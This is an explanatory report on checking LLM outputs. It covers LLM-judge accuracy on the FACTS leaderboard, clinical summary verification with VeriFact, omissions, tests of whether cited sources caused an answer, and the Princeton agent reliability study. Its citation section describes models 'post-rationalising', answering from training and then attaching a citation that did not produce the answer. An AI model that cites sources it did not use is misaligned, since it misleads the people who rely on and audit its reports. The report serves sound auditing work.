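*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) shows that newer models were not always better at keeping to a document. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, while its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 69.0%. GPT-5 scored 69.6% and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%. These models are no longer the newest, so the scores are more useful as evidence that the task was still difficult at the end of 2025 than as a guide to choosing a supplier today.

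Cheng and colleagues also tested the judges on 320 answers that people had already rated, accepting 252 and rejecting 68. The table below shows the counts that correspond to the published precision and recall rates. It compares Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the judges in the original benchmark, with the two judges in the current version. The last row shows the result of accepting every answer.

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Unsupported answers caught, out of 68 | Supported answers wrongly rejected, out of 252 |
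|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, original instructions | 80.9% | 10 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised instructions | 75.9% | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5, revised instructions | 71.6% | 46 | 69 |
| Accepting every answer | 78.8% | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of the judges tested, although it missed 58 of the 68 unsupported answers. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose the new judges by a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported answers. The new judges catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. The human raters agreed with only 46 of GPT-5's 115 rejections.

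Some disagreements may be the human rater's mistake. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in health care, describes a GPT-4o judge that caught subtle errors human reviewers had missed, such as drugs for other conditions in an answer about asthma. The same work suggests that clear instructions help. On a scale from 0 to 3, the judge's average distance from the human scores fell from 1.20 to 0.94 when its developers added examples, and to 0.62 when they added detailed guidelines.

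The two current judges accepted an average of about 70% of the 320 answers, while the human raters accepted 79%. A benchmark score of 70% therefore does not show that 30% of a model's answers contained unsupported claims. The judges' errors may also affect some models more than others, which makes small differences in the ranking hard to interpret. The judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, are also among the ranked models. Cheng and colleagues average the scores of two judges from different companies because models tend to favour their own output.

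### From single claims to whole answers

A high score for individual claims can hide a large number of flawed answers. Suppose a summary contains 20 claims, and the record supports each one with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that it supports all of them is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

About one summary in three would therefore contain at least one unsupported claim, even though the claim-level score is 98%. Error rates near 2% occur in practice. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences in notes written by language models and classed 1.47% as hallucinations, meaning they had no basis in the original data. If such errors were independent, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one.

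Errors are not necessarily independent. In 100 summaries of 20 claims each, a score of 98% means 40 unsupported claims. The number of summaries free of errors could be as low as 60, if each unsupported claim is in a different summary, or as high as 98, if they all fall in two. The results for GPT-4o in SourceCheckup suggest some clustering. With 70% of statements supported and errors independent, a response with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time, but slightly more than half of the actual responses were. Unless most responses contained only one or two statements, the unsupported ones must have been concentrated in some responses. A hospital that wants to know how many summaries its doctors will have to correct therefore needs to count the flawed summaries directly.

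Neither kind of score reflects how serious an error is. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary that called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" when the correct word was "moderate". Such an error could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment, but in a summary of 20 claims it would lower the score to 95%, as much as an incorrect meal time would. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, clinicians judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect diagnosis or treatment. A hospital could require a doctor to check every claim about diagnoses, doses and allergies that VeriFact does not mark as supported, whatever the overall score.

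### Omissions

VeriFact checks the claims in a summary, so it cannot detect a fact that the summary leaves out. A summary that correctly describes an operation but omits the patient's drug allergy can score 100%. Deleting every sentence that is hard to verify would raise a summary's score.

Omissions appear to be at least as common as hallucinations in clinical summaries. Asgari and colleagues found an omission rate of 3.45%, more than twice the hallucination rate. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on summaries from a tool then being adopted across the United States. Most comments were positive, but when the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. At a Dutch university hospital, 6.8% of generated discharge summaries received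 low marks for completeness, which *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* attributes to omissions, not fabrication.

Reports from doctors may understate the problem. Epocrates describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford Health Care in which an AI agent sent draft summaries overnight to 11 hospital doctors, who could use, edit or ignore them. The doctors reported some omissions and inaccuracies but few hallucinations, and generally rated the risk as low, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. Doctors can recognise a false statement while reading a draft, but to notice an omission they have to remember the missing information or do the record review that the draft was supposed to save them.

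An automatic check for omissions would have to start from the record and look for facts missing from the summary. VeriFact already splits the record into facts, but most of them do not belong in a short summary, so somebody has to decide which are essential. In another benchmark, which Cheng and colleagues use to test answers to questions about images, people list the essential facts for each question. An LLM judge then checks whether the answer covers them and, separately, whether it contains contradictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 58.8%, but did both in only 46.9%. The judge's coverage scores had a correlation of 0.64 with human scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so this check is also imprecise. For routine summaries, a hospital could draw up one list for all patients, with items such as allergies, new medicines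 and follow-up appointments.

### Outdated and contradictory records

VeriFact treats every note in a patient's record as true. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that records contain wrong diagnoses, misunderstandings and outdated text copied from earlier notes. When a doctor writes a new note to correct an error, the old note usually remains, and VeriFact can still retrieve it.

A note from January might record an allergy to penicillin, and a note from March might report that a test had ruled it out. If a summary written in April says the patient is allergic, the January note supports the claim and the March note contradicts it. VeriFact has no separate verdict for conflicting evidence, so the judge has to decide which note to follow. If the search returns only the January note, the judge has no evidence against the claim.

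The judge receives dates, unlike the agents in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, which could not see that a policy was not in force. But it may make little use of them. Chung and colleagues tried presenting the facts with absolute dates, with times relative to the patient's discharge, and in order of relevance. No format was clearly better, which they interpret as a sign that the judge was insensitive to the facts' order and timing. They did not test conflicting notes separately, so the study does not show how often VeriFact accepts an outdated claim.

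Restricting the search to the current hospital stay would exclude many old notes, but VeriFact agreed with clinicians more often when it searched the whole record, presumably because earlier notes contain much of a patient's medical history. Another option is to keep the old notes and mark which statements are no longer valid. The provenance model of Wang and colleagues has separate relations for evidence that supports a claim, contradicts it or invalidates it. With these relations, the March note could invalidate the January entry without deleting it, and a checker could exclude the entry from the evidence for current allergies.

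Copied notes cause a related problem. If staff paste the January entry into five later notes, the search may return six facts supporting the allergy and one contradicting it. All six come from one observation, but Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can sway a language model. Each copy also carries a later date, so a rule that prefers the newest note could choose the error. To avoid this, the record would have to link each copy to the original entry.

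### Why a fully supported answer can be wrong

Even a perfect judge with a complete and consistent record can accept a false claim. If a laboratory swapped two blood samples, the patient's record contains another person's result, and any summary that quotes it accurately is wrong about the patient. Chung and colleagues' reference answers cannot reveal such errors either, because the clinicians judged each statement only against the notes. The 93% agreement therefore measures how well VeriFact checks statements against the record, not how often the record is correct.

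A source may also be accurate but not apply to the case. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the user's situation, which depends on the source's date, the population it covers and the institution behind it. A guideline can support a dose for adults that would be dangerous for a child. If an answer states the dose without mentioning age, a check that compares the claim only with the guideline's table of doses may accept it.

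Claims that are each supported by the record can also mislead when combined. Suppose a record shows that a patient started a new drug on Monday and developed a rash on Tuesday, and that a dressing caused the rash. A summary that mentions only the drug and the rash contains two supported claims, but it could lead a doctor to conclude that the drug caused the rash and stop a useful medicine. Splitting the summary into claims makes this harder to detect because the judge checks each claim separately and the false conclusion is not in the text.

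Support checking works best for finding errors that a language model introduces when it summarises or quotes. Finding errors already in the record requires evidence from outside it. A doctor can, for example, repeat the blood test or ask the patient about the allergy.

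## Testing whether the cited source produced the answer

A support check cannot distinguish a faithful citation from one that the model added after producing its answer. The difference matters when the source changes. If the maintenance agent's answer of "12 bar" comes from its training rather than from the new manual it cites, it may keep answering "12 bar" after the engineering department lowers the limit to 11.

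*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation. The model must have received the document, and the document must support the statement and have causally influenced it. The paper uses the term "post-rationalisation" for cases where a model answers from its training and then looks for a document that supports the answer.

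### The planted-phrase experiment

Some systems generate an answer first and then search for citations, so their citations cannot show where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues tested a system more likely to cite the sources it used. It ran on Command R+, a 2024 model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents and cite them.

The researchers gave the model real user questions, each with five passages from Wikipedia. They took short cited phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added each phrase to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The phrase alone doesn't show which penguin is the biggest, so if the model now cited the altered document for that phrase, they concluded that the model was matching words.

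| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A relevant document that the model had not cited | 57% |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's summary reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the experiment measured how often the model cited documents that the researchers had altered, not ordinary citations. The two high rates are also for relevant documents, which the model might have cited in a second run for other reasons. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeats the experiment and adds a control that the original lacked.

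The test also assumes that the added phrase does not change how the model arrives at its answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that checking this would require examining the model's internal states. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) studies how a model generates citations internally. The 2024 experiment is good evidence that a model trained to cite can attach citations by matching words, but it doesn't show how often current models do so.

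### Matching a quotation to the trace

The easiest check is whether the quoted text appears in the trace. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) built this check into an agent that uses tools such as text recognition, web search and a calculator to answer questions about images. For every sentence of its answer, the agent writes a record that names a tool call, quotes part of the result, and states whether the sentence repeats the quotation, condenses it or draws an inference from it.

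In one example, an agent is asked when the manufacturer shown in a picture first entered motorcycle racing. The records link the manufacturer's name to an image description and the year to a web search. The agent also ran text recognition, but no sentence cites the result. An ordinary trace would list all three calls without showing which ones were cited.

Yu and colleagues required every quotation in their training data to match part of the logged result character for character. Simple software can check this rule, which catches invented quotations. A person or model must still judge whether the sentence follows from the quotation, especially for the one-third of records that involve condensing or inference. In the final evaluation, an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked both the quotations and the judgements.

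The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. During the last stage of training, a correct answer earned no reward if any of its records failed the check. The share of answers whose records all passed rose from 77.5% to 93.6%. Requiring evidence for each sentence did not reduce accuracy on this benchmark. The agent answered 78.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.9% for the same model trained to use the tools without writing records, and it made 30% fewer tool calls.

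A matching quotation can still come from the wrong place. The figure "12" might also appear in a page number, and the two pump manuals share most of their sentences, so the record must identify the document and its version as well as the words. Even a perfect match shows only that the agent received the text, and Yu and colleagues caution that their check doesn't prove the model used the evidence.

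### Removing a passage

If a passage contributed to an answer, removing it should make that answer less likely. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to find the sentences that led a model to a statement. The method can also explain errors. If the agent misreads the manual and writes "21 bar", no passage supports the figure, but removing sentences can reveal which one the agent misread.

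The simplest procedure, known as leave-one-out, removes one sentence at a time and needs a separate run for each. ContextCite instead removes random groups of sentences, so that each sentence is absent from about half of the runs. In every run it calculates the probability that the model would generate its original response *R* to the question *Q*:

*f*(*v*) = *p*(*R* | remaining sentences, *Q*)

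Here *v* is a list with a 1 for each sentence that remains and a 0 for each one removed. ContextCite then fits a linear model to the logarithm of the odds:

log [*f*(*v*) / (1 − *f*(*v*))] ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

The weight *w*ᵢ estimates how much sentence *i* contributed, and *b* is a constant. Since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, the fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, which reduces the number of runs it needs. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 98. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out in other ways, for instance by substituting a smaller model.

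Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and summarisation with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They scored it by how well its weights predicted the effect of further removals, so the score didn't depend on anyone's opinion about which source the model should have used.

An agent complicates the procedure because it can search again. If the plant deleted the new manual from its store and restarted the maintenance agent, the agent might find the same figure in another file. An auditor can avoid this by taking the input of the last model call from the trace, removing the passage and repeating only that call. This tests the passage's effect on the final answer, but not on earlier steps, such as the agent's choice of search terms.

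### Finding a few sentences that reproduce the answer

A removal test shows whether an answer depended on a passage. A reviewer may also want to know how little text would have been enough to produce the answer, since a short extract is quicker to check than a long file. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes journalists and lawyers who are building a statewide database of police use of force, covering more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. When a model extracts an officer's name from a 35-page file, the journalists often read the whole file to check it.

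The researchers' system, BLIP, looks for a set of sentences from which the same model gives an equivalent answer to the same question. The complete file always meets this condition, so they add a requirement of minimality: removing any one sentence from the set must change the answer. Suppose the agent's documents contain these sentences:

1. Pump P-12 has a type B seal.
2. Pumps with a type B seal have a limit of 12 bar.
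3. Pump P-12 stands in hall 3.

All three sentences produce "12 bar" together, but the set is not minimal because the third is unnecessary. The first two form a minimal set if the model can't answer from either alone.

Searching every possible set of sentences quickly becomes impractical because *n* sentences form 2ⁿ sets. Twenty sentences give about a million sets, and 100 give more than 10³⁰. Removing sentences one at a time takes far fewer trials, but on scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens it took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as answering the original question.

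BLIP shortens the search in two phases:

1. It divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by their similarity to the question and answer. It adds blocks in this order until the model reproduces the answer. If about eight blocks are not enough, it switches to a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible cut-off points.
2. It then deletes sentences from the selected blocks, starting at the end. After each successful deletion it tries to delete twice as many sentences, and after a failure it goes back to one. It repeats this until it can't delete any further sentence without changing the answer.

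Starting at the end leaves the beginning of the prompt unchanged between trials. This saves money because providers charge less for input their systems have recently processed.

The result is always minimal, meaning that deleting any one sentence changes the answer, but it is not always the smallest set possible. Suppose the model gives the right answer from sentence 1 alone and from sentences 1, 2 and 3 together, but from no other selection. A search that has reached all three stops there, because deleting any one of them changes the answer. Lin and colleagues found that a path of single deletions led from the full text to the small set in 96–100% of tasks, depending on the model and dataset.

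The table shows results for the recommended version of BLIP with GPT-4o mini, an older and inexpensive model. The added cost is a multiple of the cost of the original question.

| Type of text | Average length in tokens | Share of the text in the set | Cost | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (Qasper) | 8,972 | 3.3% | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| Wikipedia (NL_DEV) | 7,957 | 4.6% | 1.1 | 8.3 |
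| Wikipedia (HotpotQA) | 1,233 | 7.9% | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Legal contracts (CUAD) | 9,964 | 2.8% | 1.4 | 9.8 |
| Medical texts (PubMedQA) | 891 | 11.3% | 1.2 | 4.2 |

The times exclude preparing the similarity data, which the researchers did in advance. An organisation that checked every answer this way would therefore spend somewhat more than twice as much time per question.

Lin and colleagues report 100% accuracy for BLIP, but the design guarantees this because BLIP accepts only sets that reproduce the answer. Their comparison with citations is more informative. When they asked GPT-4o to list the sentences behind an answer, those sentences reproduced the answer in only 65–79% of cases. On tables where the correct rows were known, BLIP's set always included those rows, and for 96–100% of questions it contained nothing else.

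A set that reproduces an answer does not necessarily justify it. If someone asks when a paper appeared, the model may take the correct year from a line in the reference list about a different paper. The number 3 alone could form a minimal set for a question about the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, because the average is also 3. In a small user study, eight people rated BLIP's extracts 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, against 3.1 for passages from an ordinary search. But one extract named a reporting officer without making clear whether he had used force. A person still has to read the extract and decide whether it supports the answer.

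### Two documents that state the same fact

Suppose the plant has also issued a maintenance bulletin that gives the limit for P-12 as 12 bar, and the agent receives both the bulletin and the new manual. The agent answers "12 bar" with probability 0.9 if it receives at least one of them, and with probability 0.1 if it receives neither.

| New manual | Bulletin | Probability of "12 bar" |
|---|---|---|
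| Present | Present | 0.9 |
| Removed | Present | 0.9 |
| Present | Removed | 0.9 |
| Removed | Removed | 0.1 |

The last row shows that the answer depends on having at least one of the two documents. Leave-one-out covers only the first three rows, where removing either document alone changes nothing, so an auditor might conclude that the agent used neither and answered from memory. Yu and colleagues faced this problem when they filtered their training data by removing cited evidence. They note that an unchanged answer may mean another tool result contained the same information or the model could answer from memory. They discarded these records as a precaution, which also rejects genuine citations to facts that appear twice.

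Some of ContextCite's random removals leave out both documents. The average probability of "12 bar" is 0.9 when the manual is present and 0.5 when it is absent, so the manual gets a positive score, and the bulletin gets the same one. But the scores don't show that the documents are interchangeable. If the agent had needed both, the probability would be 0.9 in the first row and 0.1 in the others. The averages would then be 0.5 with the manual and 0.1 without it, which is again a difference of 0.4. ContextCite's logarithmic scale also gives equal scores in the two cases. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which builds on the method, defends the linear model on the grounds that it often predicts the effects of removal well, but an auditor who suspects duplicates should look at the individual runs.

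Random removal becomes less reliable as the number of copies grows. In the earlier example of a patient's record, staff pasted a note about a penicillin allergy into five later notes, making six copies. A random run removes all six with a probability of 1 in 64, and the chance that none of 32 runs does so is

(63/64)³² ≈ 0.60

ContextCite would then have no run that showed what the model answers without the note.

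BLIP handles duplicates differently because either document is enough to reproduce the answer. It normally returns one of them, and which one depends on the search. If both remain after the first phase, BLIP deletes from the end, so it tends to keep the earlier document, whichever one the agent relied on. BLIP can also look for several minimal sets, but it isn't guaranteed to find them all. Searching for up to five raised the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of the original question.

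The plant can partly solve the problem by removing all the passages that state the limit together. If the answer changes, it depended on at least one of them, but it is harder to find out which one. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that infer a source afterwards, which give only probable results, from methods that mark the data in advance. A marker can identify the source explicitly only if it survives into the output, and an answer as short as "12 bar" leaves little room for one.

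An auditor could instead change the bulletin's figure to 13 in a test copy and repeat the call. An answer of "13 bar" would show that the model followed the bulletin in the test. But the change creates a conflict with the manual that did not exist in the original run, so the result may be little evidence of which document the model used then. The model may also have used both. Which one it used makes no practical difference while both are current, but if nobody updates the bulletin, an agent that relies on it will miss the next change to the manual.

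### Random variation between runs

An answer can change after a removal simply because the model's output varies. Lin and colleagues measured this variation by asking each of 500 questions per dataset 50 times, with the model set to always choose the most likely next token. Even then, the most common answer made up only 93–99% of the repetitions, depending on the model and dataset, or 97–99.8% when an LLM judge treated different wordings of the same answer as equal.

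These were single model calls at the most predictable setting. Suppose the maintenance agent, with all its documents, answers "12 bar" in 70% of runs and "16 bar" in 30%. If an auditor removes the new manual and gets "16 bar" once, that is weak evidence that the manual mattered, because the agent gives that answer in 30% of runs anyway. If removing the manual had no effect, five such answers in a row would occur only about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). The auditor therefore has to repeat the call with and without the manual. ContextCite reduces this problem by calculating the probability of the original answer directly, but it needs access to the model's probabilities.

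### Knowledge from training

A model that learned a fact in training may give the same answer after an auditor removes every document containing that fact. BLIP could then delete every sentence and still obtain the answer. This shows that the model can answer without the documents, but it may still have used them in the original run.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) tests whether an answer came from the retrieved documents or the model's training by changing the fact instead of removing it. The test replaces a value with a false one everywhere in the retrieved passages, including their titles, and runs the model again. If an auditor changes "12 bar" to "13 bar", an answer of "13 bar" shows that the model used the documents, while "12 bar" shows that it relied on its training. The test discards cases in which the model gives both values or neither. It also excludes values that appear in the question,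 because the tester cannot change the question.

Replacing the value everywhere also avoids the difficulty with duplicates, although it doesn't identify which copy the model used. If the false value is implausible, such as 1,200 bar, the model might reject it and rely on its training instead, even though it would have used the true value. The plant has to run the test on a separate copy of the documents so that no working agent reads the false limit.

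### What an auditor can report

For the answer "12 bar" with a citation to the new manual, the tests would justify these statements:

| Result | What the auditor can report |
|---|---|
| The quotation matches the logged tool result | The agent received this sentence from the new manual before it answered. |
| The answer changes consistently when the sentence is absent | With the other documents unchanged, the model's answer depends on this sentence. |
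| The answer stays the same when the sentence is absent | The model does not need this sentence to give the answer. It may have used it, another copy or its training. |
| A minimal set reproduces the answer | These sentences are enough for the model to give this answer. |
| The answer follows a changed value | The model takes this figure from the documents and not from its training. |

Only the statement about the quotation describes the original run directly. The others describe how the model behaves when the run is repeated, so the auditor has to use the same model version, settings and instructions. If the supplier has since replaced the model, the tests show how the new model uses the manual but can't establish whether the old one used it.

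The plant does not need to run every test on every answer. If a technician will read the manual before acting, they can use a matched quotation to find the relevant passage. The plant could run the changed-value test on a sample of pumps before letting the agent write limits to a controller. If the agent still reports the old figure after the value is changed, it is likely to miss the next revision of the manual.

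## Measuring behaviour over repeated runs: the Princeton reliability study

An auditor who removes a document and repeats a run needs to know how much the agent's answers vary when the documents stay the same. An operator needs to know this too, because one successful run doesn't show that the next will succeed. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured this variation for agents running 15 different models. They also tested how well the agents performed under changed conditions, whether their stated confidence matched their results, and how often they broke rules.

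### Why identical requests give different results

A language model generates text one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then selects one. A setting called temperature controls how random the selection is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the same input should always give the same text. In practice it often doesn't, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 analysis by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why.

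Part of the cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and the same happens when it adds the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. A language model performs a huge number of such additions, so changing their order can slightly alter its probabilities.

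The order changes because providers process requests from several customers in batches. Willison (2025) quotes the central finding that batch sizes vary with server load. A customer's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. A common explanation is that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, but this is not the cause according to the analysis.

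When two tokens are almost equally likely, a slight change in probability can change which one the model picks. The model then generates everything after that token from a different text. The effect can grow in an agent. The maintenance agent might search for "P-12 pressure limit" in one run and "P-12 maximum pressure" in the next, and receive different files.

*Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Lu, 2025) reports a Thinking Machines test in which a thousand identical requests to the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. The most common text appeared only 78 times. Many of the texts may have had the same meaning, since Lin and colleagues found that answers varied much less when they counted different wordings of the same answer as equal.

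Thinking Machines also wrote software whose results don't depend on batch size. According to a post on OpenAI's developer forum, also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, every run then produced the same text, but the time for a task rose from 26 seconds to 42. Another remedy is to calculate with more digits. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) store a model's parameters as 16-bit numbers to save memory but calculate in 32 bits. A company that rents a model through an API usually can't use either remedy. Even a fully repeatable model would not make an agent repeatable if the web pages or databases the agent reads change between runs.

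### The tasks and test conditions

Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks. The first was the 165 questions in the validation set of the GAIA benchmark, which require web searches, files or calculations. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer. The second set came from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. A program plays the customer, and the agent can change bookings or issue refunds. At the end, software compares the database with the correct final state. Cuadron and colleagues had earlier found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

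Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before answering, do not offer this setting. Some of the variation in those models' results may therefore come from random sampling, which makes their consistency harder to compare with that of the other models.

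The researchers then repeated the tasks under three kinds of change:

- GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, fragments and typing errors.
- Software injected faults such as timeouts, server errors and refused connections, with a probability of 20% per call.
- Data and tools changed format without changing meaning. For example, "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM" and "flight_number" became "flightNumber".

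After finishing a task, each model gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 for its result. GPT-4o also checked the traces, as an LLM judge, for broken rules and other errors.

### Consistency of outcomes

To illustrate consistency, *New Paper*, the team's newsletter article about the study, uses the protection systems of nuclear reactors, which must respond identically every time conditions call for a shutdown. For an agent, outcome consistency measures the extent to which repeated runs of the same task end the same way, in success or failure.

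Let *p* be the share of runs that succeed. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of the results is *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest when half the runs succeed, where it equals 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 gives a measure of inconsistency from 0 to 1, and subtracting that from 1 gives consistency:

1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/0.25 = 1 − 4*p* + 4*p*² = (2*p* − 1)²

With five runs, only three scores are possible:

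| Successes in 5 runs | *p* | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.04 |

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs of a task has a consistency score of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, while one that fails all five scores (−1)² = 1. The measure deliberately counts constant failure as perfect consistency, because a company can exclude a task that always fails or send it to a person. Suppose two agents each have a success rate of 60%. One always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so its average consistency is 1. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task, so its true consistency is 0.04, and nobody can tell in advance which of its runs to check.

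The study's public dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, averages the scores over GAIA and τ-bench. Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent, which solves 16.7% of tasks, scores 0.80, while one that solves 71.1% scores 0.71. Since a task with both successes and failures in its five runs contributes either 0.36 or 0.04 to the average, a score of 0.71 means that about 30% to 45% of tasks had mixed results.

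These scores slightly overstate consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of success has a true consistency of 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.2 because the runs will sometimes agree by chance. The bias shrinks with more runs.

Scores from the study's first preprint are not comparable with the current ones. The original formula used an estimate of variance that was too large for this purpose, so any task with mixed results received a negative score, which the software raised to zero. A task with four successes in five runs therefore scored zero for consistency. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the final paper uses the corrected formula.

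### Eight successes in a row

Benchmarks often report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. This suits tasks where a user can try several times and recognise a good result. An operator who needs the agent to work every time should look at pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. If an agent has a 90% chance of success in each independent run, its chance of eight successes in a row is

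0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

The agent's chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs is more than 99.99999%. The same agent can look almost perfect or fail more often than not, depending on the measure. Rabanser and colleagues found a substantial gap between the two measures for every model.

The 43% applies when every run of a task has a 90% chance of success. An agent can also average 90% by always succeeding on nine tasks in ten and always failing on the tenth, and then 90% of tasks will show eight successes in a row. For an average success rate of 90%, the share of tasks with eight successes in a row can therefore lie anywhere between 43% and 90%, so the plant has to repeat individual tasks to find out where its agent falls in that range.

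### Consistency of steps and cost

Two successful runs can still differ in what the agent did. Rabanser and colleagues compare runs by how often each type of action occurs and, separately, by the order of the actions.

For the comparison of frequencies, let *P* and *Q* be the shares of each action type in two runs, and *M* their average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the runs is

½*D*(*P*, *M*) + ½*D*(*Q*, *M*)

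where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the runs have no action type in common. The consistency score is 1 minus the average over all pairs of runs. Princeton's *Methodology*, an earlier description of the measures, instead uses the square root of the divergence and compares only successful runs, so anyone repeating the study should check which version they follow.

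To score the order, the researchers count the fewest insertions, deletions or replacements that turn one sequence into the other, divide by the length of the longer sequence, and subtract the result from 1. Suppose the maintenance agent searches the store, opens the manual and then writes the limit to the controller. In a second run it writes the limit first, then searches the store and opens the manual. Both runs contain the same actions, so the frequency score is 1. Moving the write takes one deletion and one insertion, so the order score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. Both runs might leave the right limit in the controller, but in the second the agent wrote the limit before looking it up.

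This kind of variation was common. On the dashboard, frequency scores range from 0.77 to 0.90 and order scores from 0.58 to 0.78. The researchers conclude that agents take similar types of action from run to run but in different orders.

For cost, time, number of API calls and other resources, the Princeton study divides the standard deviation over the runs by the mean, averages these ratios and takes exp(−average). If each resource typically varies by 30% of its mean, the score is *e*⁻⁰·³ ≈ 0.74. The dashboard scores of 0.68 to 0.81 correspond to variation of very roughly 20% to 40%. Resource use varied more on GAIA than on τ-bench, and the variation increased on GAIA's harder questions, where Gemini and many Claude models took far more actions.

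Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which would increase the variation between runs. Their results fit this explanation, but the study did not separate the effect of size from other differences between the models.

### Robustness to faults and rewording

Each robustness score is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the success rate under the original ones, capped at 1. If an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 68% when users rephrase their requests, its score is 68/80 = 0.85. Because the score depends only on overall success rates, it doesn't reflect changes that cancel out. An agent that solves one half of the tasks as originally worded and only the other half after rewording would score 1.

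Most models scored close to 1 for injected faults and changed formats. The fault scores may reflect the design of the test more than the reliability of the agents. In the code outline published with the paper, the software that injects a fault also retries the failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The probability that all three retries fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105. If the actual software works this way, the agent encounters a fault in only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.105), although faults are injected into 20%.

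The models differed more in how well they handled rewording, with dashboard scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Most recent models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost much more on GAIA. According to the researchers, a customer-service request in τ-bench leads to a small set of valid actions however the customer phrases it, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead the agent to a different web search, which compounds the error.

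The rewording sometimes changed the task. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work them out. GPT-4o had instructions to preserve all the information, and a filter removed very short versions, but the published procedure includes no human check that the meaning stayed the same. Some of the measured differences may therefore come from tasks that became easier or harder.

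### Calibration and the ability to flag failures

The confidence a model states after a task is a declared record, like a citation or an explanation, but researchers can test it by comparing many of these statements with the task results. Rabanser and colleagues do this with three measures.

To calculate the calibration score, the researchers group answers by stated confidence, such as 80% to 90%. In each group, they take the difference between the average confidence and the success rate. They average these differences, giving larger groups more weight, and subtract the result from 1.

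Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score combines both properties. If *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is

1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

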